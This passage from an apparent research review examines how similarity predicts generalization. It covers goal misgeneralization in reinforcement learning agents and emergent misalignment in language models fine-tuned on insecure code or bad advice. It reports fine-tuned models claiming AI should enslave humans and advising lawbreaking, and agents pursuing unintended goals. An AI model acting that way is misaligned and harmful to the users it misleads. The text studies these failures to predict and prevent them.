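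The choice of test inputs can mislead as well. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dujmović and colleagues on how RSA can make systems that compute different functions look alike when the set of inputs is limited. For example, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network that responds to cows and one that responds to grass may produce nearly the same distances. Similarly, the coin was always at the end of the level in the CoinRun agent's training, so an analysis of the agent's activations on those levels could not show whether they reflected the coin or the end of the level.

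*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows a related problem in a simulation. Two systems partly agreed on the quantity they used to make a decision, and they also shared fluctuations unrelated to the task. As these fluctuations grew, they masked the task-related agreement in the RSA score, while a measure that compared only the decision quantities hardly changed. The two measures were still positively correlated in comparisons of real models with recordings from monkeys, so RSA was not useless in practice.

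In one experiment, the imbalance between easy and hard properties did predict what a learner would pick up next. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that had already learned both properties and trained new classifiers on its activations, using a label that depended equally on each property. They then tested the classifiers on inputs where the two properties pointed to different labels. The classifiers strongly favoured the easy property if both had been highly reliable predictors of the label during training, but relied on the two about equally if both had been weak predictors.

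The kernel may explain this. When an output layer is trained by gradient descent, each property's influence on the output initially grows in proportion to the square of the shift that property produces in the activations. Given the variance shares above, the easy property's influence would at first grow about ten times as fast as the hard one's. Once the easy property predicted the label well, little error would be left for the hard one to reduce.

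This resembles the CoinRun problem. The result suggests that measuring how strongly a network already represents each cue could help predict which cue it will follow after further training. But the researchers trained only a classifier on top of existing activations. An agent trained from scratch develops its representations and its goal at the same time, so there are no finished distances to measure beforehand.

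### Learning human values from human-like similarities

A few studies test how similarity affects learning. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an agent learns human values better when the actions it treats as similar are the ones people find similar. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi after a ride to work. People rated the actions for morality and nine other qualities on a scale from 0 to 100, and other people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. The researchers also obtained similarities for these pairs from 20 language models, calculating distances between the descriptions' representations in 16 of them and asking the other four to rate the pairs. The models' similarities agreed only modestly with the human ones, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.40.

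Each agent received one model's similarities and kept them throughout. In the learning phase, it made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received the human rating of each action it chose, with a little noise. It then chose among the other 25 actions without any further feedback. It predicted the rating of an action by kernel regression, which combines the ratings of known actions according to their similarities. In the simplest case, the agent has tried two actions with ratings y₁ and y₂. If each has similarity *c* to a new action, *p* is their similarity to each other, and *v* is the similarity of an action to itself, the predicted rating is

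c (y₁ + y₂) ÷ (v + p).

An error in *c* changes the prediction proportionally, while an error in *p* affects only part of the denominator. Wynn and colleagues therefore expected the similarities between old and new actions to matter most.

The results mostly agreed. For four of the ten qualities, the table gives the correlation between how human-like an agent's similarities were and the average rating of the new actions it chose.

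| Quality | Human-likeness over all pairs | Over pairs of old actions | Over pairs of an old and a new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For every quality except difficulty, the human-likeness of similarities between an old and a new action was the best predictor. A generalization gradient depends on these old-to-new distances. For difficulty, human-like similarities brought no significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ in what they find hard.

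In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues compared human similarities with similarities based only on the number of characters in each description. Agents using human similarities chose new actions with an average morality rating of 71, against 52 for agents using length-based similarities. When the goal was instead to choose long descriptions, agents using length-based similarities scored higher during learning (80 against 70). A similarity space that suits one goal may therefore be wrong for another, as Goodman's objection would suggest. On new actions, however, the length-based similarities did slightly worse even for this goal (44 against 48), which the researchers attribute to a few unlucky divisions of the actions into old and new.

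These agents generalized by similarity because kernel regression always does. So the experiments support the claim that human-like similarities would help a learner that relies on them, but they don't show that a neural network relies on its own internal distances this way. Wynn and colleagues came closer to testing this with nine language models, which read a list of earlier actions and their ratings and then chose the next action. The correlation between human-like similarities and the average rating was only 0.1. But most of the models made fewer than one immoral choice on average, which left little room for similarity to make a difference. Wynn and colleagues think this is because developers had already trained the models extensively to follow human preferences.

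## Reinforcement learning agents trained on ambiguous goals

Reinforcement learning agents allow a more direct test, because a researcher can place two objects in front of a trained agent and count how often it reaches each one. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, many ways of training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other environments. Researchers can't tell from the lemma which goal an agent will adopt, so they have had to train agents and observe their choices.

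### The coin, the keys and the yellow gem

To test how much the coin's fixed position mattered in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more.

Even the original agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) checked this with a similar agent on 50,000 levels. The agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, compared with 55.5 per cent for a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. They think it plausible that the agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin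 in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts generalized differently despite learning from the same levels, so a similarity space fitted to the critic's estimates would mispredict where the agent goes.

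Similarity doesn't seem to explain the result of another of their experiments. The agent received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had to pick up a key before every reward, so training could reinforce key collecting directly, even if the agent never confused keys with chests. Reward can also strengthen behaviour that plays no part in earning it. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common whenever it was correlated with actions that earned reward.

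The experiment most like a psychologist's test of similarity separated colour from shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. In terms of Nosofsky's model, colour seemed to have a greater attention weight than shape.

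### The same training, opposite preferences

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a different explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original maze game shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and were exactly the same shade of yellow.

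The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined each network's starting parameters and its training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents still strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent, so the difference was in their goals rather than their skill.

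The explanation lies in how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background the objects appear in the channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
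| Yellow gem | gem | gem |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel, and both work perfectly in training. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to choose by colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent goes to the line, because it looks exactly like the training goal, and seems to choose by shape. An agent that relies on the red channel makes the opposite choices.

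With black backgrounds, 100 newly trained agents were split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones explained 56 per cent of the variance in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Some agents didn't fit the explanation, including one that preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape as well.

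These results show that similarity as humans perceive it cannot, on its own, predict an agent's preference. A map of human colour perception gives the same forecast for every agent, even though some agents turn out to have opposite preferences. Similarity can still explain each agent's choice if the theorist measures it in the channel the agent uses. But the random seed partly determines that channel, so even a perfect map of one agent could fail for another with the same training. From the training procedure, a theorist could at most predict how often each preference will occur.

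Rare preferences are even harder to anticipate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would probably not have seen this preference.

### Coherent preferences in 298 agents

Brown and Young studied how an agent's preferences depend on its whole training history. Their agents moved through small mazes, receiving 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other move. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. Some agents trained on a single goal, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. In some cases the maze also contained a second object that earned nothing. This gave 298 agents with different histories.

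The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included circles and hollow diamonds, shapes that no agent had met in training. An agent could have behaved erratically in these tests, since training had never required it to choose between most of the objects. To check whether its preferences were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* was

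1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A single set of scores can't represent an agent that prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the line and the gem. The balance also depended on the particular shape and colour, so no single ratio of shape to colour would have predicted all the results. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also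 black.

Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one remained weak. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

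### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from an agent's history. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with a model that has only ten adjustable numbers, and simulates the agent's training on that model.

The method first describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else. The ten adjustable numbers form a second list, *w*. The value of an object is

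V(φ) = φ · S w,

where *S* is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature changes the value of another.

Next, the method converts values into choices. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the probability of reaching *a* first is

e^(V_a) ÷ (e^(V_a) + e^(V_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents the possibility of reaching neither.

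The method then simulates each stage of training by adjusting *w* in small steps. Each step increases *p* + τ h(p), where *p* is the probability of reaching the goal and *h* is the entropy of *p*, which is largest when *p* is one half. The entropy term keeps the goal's value from rising forever. If the maze contains no other object, the value settles at 1/τ. The final *w* from one stage is the starting point for the next.

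Finally, a computer searches for the saliency matrix, τ and the starting value of *w* that make the simulated choices match the observed ones. These 57 numbers are the same for all 298 agents.

In the simplest case, *w* starts at zero and training continues until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Training on a goal φ_g then gives any other object φ′ the value

V(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀ φ_g) ÷ (φ_g · SSᵀ φ_g).

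The matrix SSᵀ (the saliency matrix times its transpose) therefore measures similarity. The new object's value rises with its inner product with the trained goal under SSᵀ. The fraction has the same form as the kernel ratio K(x, x′)/K(x, x), which gave the share of a gradient step that carries over from one input to another. But Brown and Young infer this kernel from behaviour and keep it fixed throughout training.

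Suppose that shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, features don't affect each other, and the target value 1/τ is 1. SSᵀ then gives a shared shape a weight of 2², or 4, and a shared colour a weight of 1. A red cross compared with itself scores 4 + 1 = 5. After training on a red cross, the value of a blue cross is 4/5, or 0.8, and the value of a red ring is 1/5, or 0.2. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that the agent reaches the cross first 50 per cent of the time, the ring first 27 per cent, and neither 22 per cent.

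Now suppose the agent trains on a red ring. The ring's value starts at 0.2 because the agent has already learned to value red, so only 0.8 remains to be learned. The ring feature receives four fifths of this, or 0.64, and red receives the other 0.16.

| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
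| Ring | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The example reproduces the main effects that Brown and Young observed. Crosses keep their value although the second stage never rewarded them. The shared colour grows stronger, and the ring gains 0.64 instead of the 0.80 it would have on its own. Reversing the order would leave the ring at 0.80 and the cross at 0.64. If the second goal were a blue ring, it would start with no value, the ring would gain the full 0.80, and the order would make no difference.

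The fitted matrix is less regular. The next table shows how much of a trained object's gain in value carries over to objects that share only its shape or only its colour, as calculated from this matrix.

| Trained goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.63 | Red ring: 0.25 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.42 | Red ring: 0.47 |
| Black cross | Red cross: 0.88 | Black ring: 0.02 |

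The final preference depends on these gains and on the values that the objects had before training. The gains still show how much a forecast depends on details such as the goal object. Shape dominates when the goal is a black cross, but matters about as much as colour when it is a red diamond.

### A resemblance to animal conditioning

The ring's reduced gain resembles an effect called blocking in animals. Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after one signal until they learned to expect it. He then presented that signal together with a new one, reliably followed by the same shock. The rats learned very little about the new signal.

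The best-known explanation is a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. As Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, present it, the strength of the association between a signal *A* and the outcome changes on each trial by

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T).

Here α depends on how noticeable the signal is, β depends on the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and V_T is the combined strength of all the signals present. Learning therefore depends on the part of the outcome that the signals together do not yet predict. If the old signal already predicts the shock fully, the new one gains no strength.

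Brown and Young acknowledge the resemblance to their own method. In the worked example, the target value of 1 corresponds to λ and the object's total value to V_T. Blocking is only partial there because red had a value of 0.2 before the second stage. If colour had a salience of 2 and shape a salience of 1, red would already have had a value of 0.8, and the ring would gain only 0.04 instead of 0.20. The example also shows overshadowing, in which an animal learns about two signals together and the more noticeable one gains more strength. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the Rescorla–Wagner model explains overshadowing with the same salience terms.

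The resemblance doesn't establish that agents and animals learn in the same way. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that blocking occurs because animals stop paying attention to signals that predict the outcome relatively poorly. Pearce and Bouton report evidence for both explanations and conclude that blocking probably has several causes. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* reports that some researchers have had difficulty replicating the effect in rats.

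Psychologists also disagree about what the learner attaches value to. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each signal has its own strength and the strengths add up. *SSCC TD* explains that two stimuli affect each other in this model to the extent that they share elements. In a rival model by John Pearce, the learner associates the outcome with the whole combination of signals. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* describes how this model predicts the outcome from a weighted sum over all the combinations the learner has met. An agent that learned this way would value a red cross as a unit, and would value a blue cross only because it resembles a red one. Brown and Young use additive equations, but suggest that Pearce's model could inspire a future version.

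### How good the forecasts are

Brown and Young measured the error of each forecast with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) equal the observed ones. They compared their method with simpler alternatives in two tests. In the first, they fitted the models to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the preferences of agents with the remaining histories. In the second, they fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two.

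| Method | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Pairs of features added, but no effects of one feature on another | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

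The full method had the lowest error in both tests. The version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. On the data used for fitting, the full method picked the object that the agent preferred in 88 per cent of the clear-cut pairs. This fell to 79 per cent when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

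The evidence that training order matters is much weaker. On held-out histories, ignoring order raised the error by only 0.002, less than the standard error of about 0.003. The difference was larger for two-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation, and that their method may not fully capture them. The evidence for a resemblance to blocking therefore comes more from the preferences they observed than from the method's overall accuracy.

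These results come close to supporting the strongest claim about similarity, that it can predict which of several rival goals a model will pursue. A single similarity measure, fitted to some agents, predicted the preferences of others with different training histories, including histories longer than those used for fitting. But Brown and Young learned the measure from the choices of trained agents rather than from human judgments or distances inside a network, so a developer could not have used it to anticipate the preferences of the first agents trained on a new kind of task.

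The forecasts also don't specifically support Shepard's curve. Under the additive rule, an object that shares neither colour nor shape with the red cross gains nothing in the worked example. Under an exponential rule, the effects of two differences multiply. If a new colour reduces the value to 0.8 and a new shape reduces it to 0.2, a blue ring should still be worth 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Brown and Young did not test an exponential rule. Their fitted measure can also be negative, which a generalization gradient of Shepard's kind can't be. For example, training on crosses lowers the value the model assigns to rings.

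Some results suggest that adding up feature values is too simple. The version with pairs of features had a lower error than the otherwise similar version without them (0.164 against 0.179), so combinations seem to matter. When values were fitted directly to each agent's choices instead of being predicted from training, the error was 0.125 with one value per feature and 0.092 with one value per object, though some of that improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust. An additive rule is also more likely to work in these mazes because every object consists of one colour and one shape. A goal such as "help the user unless it would harm someone" may not break down into separate features this way.

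Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a second agent trained on the same history with a different random seed might have had different preferences, and no method can predict such differences from the history alone. Brown and Young argue that the many related histories serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That may be true for the average effect of a feature, but the related histories give little assurance about a single agent. Brown and Young also used one type of network and one training algorithm, so the measure may not apply to others.

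### Generalization gradients in simple tasks

Dsouza (2022), in *Generalization studies in scientific fields*, tried to measure the shape of a generalization gradient, which neither of these maze studies did, using a version of Shepard's method. Dsouza trained agents on one value of a property, such as the colour of the goal, and measured how well they performed on other values. In simple grids and a three-dimensional hallway, the goal varied in saturation or across nine hues from red to green. Other experiments varied the angle of a key, the length of a pole that the agent had to balance, and the position of a spacecraft's landing pad.

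Following Shepard, Dsouza first combined the results for each pair of values. If p_ij is the performance on value *j* of an agent trained on value *i*, the strength of generalization between them is

g_ij = √[(p_ij × p_ji) ÷ (p_ii × p_jj)].

Multidimensional scaling then turned these strengths into distances. For hue and saturation, performance fell along a stretched exponential, whose exponent contains a power of the distance instead of the distance itself. Dsouza says the agents generalized to some extent before their performance dropped sharply. That description fits a curve with a power above 1, which starts out level like a Gaussian, better than it fits Shepard's formula.

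Dsouza could not recover an exponential for the angle of the key or the length of the pole. Agents trained on long poles balanced short ones better than agents trained on short poles balanced long ones. The spacecraft agent also generalized better in one direction than in the other, for reasons Dsouza could not identify. These differences don't show up in g_ij, because the formula gives the same value for both directions. For example, if performance is 1 on the trained lengths, 0.9 from long poles to short ones, and 0.4 from short to long, g_ij is 0.6 in both directions.

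Dsouza's slides on the same experiments, *Examining gradients of generalization in RL agents*, suggest that the law holds only for "neutral" properties, which don't affect how hard the task is. This restriction is sensible because poor performance with a short pole may reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to treat the two poles alike, but it excludes many of the changes that an agent will meet in practice. The experiments also provide limited evidence for any particular curve, because they used five random seeds, included no statistical test of the fit, and covered few values of each property. Nine hues form only 36 pairs, compared with 91 for Shepard's 14 colours. The experiments measured performance on a task with one goal, so they can't show which of two goals an agent would choose.

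### How the mix of training levels decides the goal

Training left the goal ambiguous in all these studies, but a developer can try to remove the ambiguity by adding levels in which the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how many of these levels, which they call distinguishing levels, are necessary. In one of their mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. They also rebuilt the keys-and-chests game.

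Ordinary training samples levels at random from a fixed mix. With too few distinguishing levels, the agents went to the corner, went to the dish or collected too many keys. They learned the intended goal once distinguishing levels made up about 1 per cent of the mix in the dish maze and about 10 per cent in the other two games. Much longer training in the dish maze helped only slightly. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues had found that when they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

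A strict Bayesian learner would have rejected "go to the corner" after a single counterexample, but the agents kept to it through many. (How the breadth of training affects the size principle is a separate question.)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare counterexamples may have so little effect. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each level, and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best possible, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, going to the corner every time lowers the mouse's average score by at most 0.01. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether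 it does depends on the agent's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. An algorithm that searches for high regret will therefore train the agent on those levels more often, without anyone identifying the rival goal beforehand. In theory, if an agent's worst regret over all mixes of levels is within ε of the minimum, its return on any mix of those levels is within ε of the best possible.

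The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. In the corner maze, all of them produced the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method could edit existing levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

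Such exact values are rarely available, and the method can fail when it relies on estimates. In the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the highest score so far. High scores were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the algorithm underestimated how much better the agent could have done there. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method avoided the wrong goal only if it could create some by editing other levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The new levels must reward the intended goal correctly, so the developer still has to know what the agent should do in them.

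## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data: does distance predict the spread?

Brown and Young could describe each goal in their mazes with a short list of features, because every object had a colour and a shape. Nobody has such a list for the questions people ask a language model, so researchers need a different measure of distance to predict how a trained behaviour will spread from one question to another. Several groups have tried using the model's activations.

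Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that no comment pointed out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to break the law. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. Copies trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, nor did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for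 example for teaching.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't aim at any one goal. The training also differs, since it taught the bad behaviour directly instead of rewarding an intended goal. But in both cases the training examples are ambiguous. Here they fit "write insecure code", "harm the user" and much else, and we can find out which of these the model learned only by asking it new questions.

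In these experiments too, models were more misaligned when prompts resembled their training data. The model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked it to respond with a Python string or in JSON, a data format that resembles code. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using examples full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. That model was most misaligned when they worded their questions like the number tasks.

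### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance could predict which questions would bring out the harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded the activations in one layer at the end of each prompt, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data. They then measured the cosine distance from each new prompt's activations to this centre.

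The test set contained 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Li and colleagues started with 2,000 prompts and kept those that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil, so that every prompt in the test set could be answered harmfully. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and averaged the scores in each group.

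Prompts closer to the centre of the training data received more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts had not simply drawn worse answers all along. The distances come from the original model, so a developer could in principle calculate them before fine-tuning.

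### The same content in a different form

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. One of their datasets teaches a model to express unpopular tastes, which can also cause emergent misalignment. In the original version, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it answers out-of-tune recorder solos. In the reformatted version, the user asks the model to write a function that returns its favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer. The researchers also reformatted bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as programming advice.

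When tested on ordinary questions, models trained in the code format showed less misalignment than models trained in the advice format, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. Distance predicts a difference in this direction, because ordinary questions look more like requests for advice than like requests for code. The result complements that of Betley and colleagues, who changed the format of the test questions instead of the training data.

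But the new format may have weakened the lesson as well as increasing its distance from the test questions. A model could learn less about harming people from a false medical rule inside a function than from the same rule given to a patient. Testing each model on questions in both formats would help to separate the two explanations. If only distance mattered, the models trained on code should give more harmful answers than the other models when the questions are about code.

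Distance failed to predict harmfulness when Li and colleagues varied the wording of individual questions. They made 200 versions of eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens (words or word fragments) to the end. Across versions of the same question, harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. The researchers also tested 100 paraphrases. The table gives the rank correlation between harmfulness and two possible predictors.

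| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.75 |
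| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.33 |

A useful distance would give strongly negative correlations, but these are close to zero. The fitted direction did better. Li and colleagues used the 822 prompts to find the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted harmfulness after fine-tuning. The effects of the rewordings are therefore partly predictable, but a single distance from the centre discards the information needed to predict them. Fitting the direction requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a developer can't use it to predict harmfulness beforehand.

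### How strong is the correlation?

Like Carstensen and colleagues' figure for vision models, the correlation of −0.73 describes group averages. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same groups averaged −0.72, which means that distance explained about 52 per cent of the variance among them. With independent scatter and 20 prompts in each group, this is what we would expect if distance explained only 5 per cent of the variance among individual prompts:

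0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 0.51.

The corresponding correlation for individual prompts is about −0.22, so a developer could use distance to identify which broad kinds of question to worry about, but it would be a weak predictor for any one question.

Some of that scatter comes from the scoring. On 200 responses, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with a human's, and two other language models agreed with the judge about equally well on a larger sample. Random scoring errors would make the relationship look weaker than it is. A bias would be more serious. For example, the judge might score bad advice more harshly than other bad answers, and three of the four datasets consist of advice.

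Li and colleagues also report the correlation for whichever layer gave the best result. The relationship appeared across many layers, so picking the best one probably exaggerates the relationship rather than creating it. But a developer who wanted a forecast before training wouldn't know which layer to use.

The choice of distance measure can reverse the result. For Gemma trained on insecure code, harmfulness fell as cosine distance increased but rose as straight-line distance increased. The activations for different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction (cosines of 0.95 to 0.99) but varied widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. The researchers consider cosine distance more meaningful because it ignores length, but they don't yet know why length is related to harmfulness.

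Another possible explanation is that the nearby prompts leave more freedom in how to answer them. "Write me a poem" allows many more harmful answers than "translate this sentence". Li and colleagues had a language model rate every prompt for this freedom. In the three advice datasets, freer prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the apparent effect of distance there may be an effect of freedom. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between freedom and distance, and distance still predicted harmfulness in the models trained on it.

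Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted the scores of individual questions without grouping them. They sampled at least 50 answers per question, which removes much of the noise. A question's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores after fine-tuning, on questions left out of the fit. This method doesn't use distance from the training data, so its predictions may partly reflect how much room a question leaves for harm. Another result is closer to a test of similarity. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more they shifted in the same direction during fine-tuning.

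Even a perfect measure of distance would predict only where misalignment appears, not whether it appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs than copies trained on secure code. When misalignment appeared, it did so late in training, after the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. Under a simple gradient, where a fixed fraction of every update carries over to other questions, we would expect misalignment and coding skill to develop together. But Schreiber and Goldstein counted misalignment only once it was statistically significant, so they could have missed a small early spread. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that misalignment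 and coding skill were too closely linked for early stopping to be a simple remedy.

### Task matters more than topic

Distance from the centre of the training data combines every way in which two prompts can differ. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated two of these differences, topic and task. They wrote prompts on three topics (medicine, finance and sports) for four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts, with a good and a harmful answer to each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on the harmful answers from each combination, then tested every copy on all 12.

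Training a model on harmful medical advice could teach it to give harmful answers about medicine, harmful advice on any topic, or harmful answers to everything, because the examples fit all three. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task as the training examples, and that changing the topic made relatively little difference. The pattern held in three models from different developers and on a broader set of 240 prompts covering 29 topics. In terms of Nosofsky's model, the task had a greater attention weight than the topic.

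The amount of misalignment also depended on the training task. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 test combinations and the three training topics.

| Task of the harmful training data | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69 | 63 |
| Advice | 60 | 52 |
| Critique | 57 | 47 |
| Summarization | 23 | 24 |

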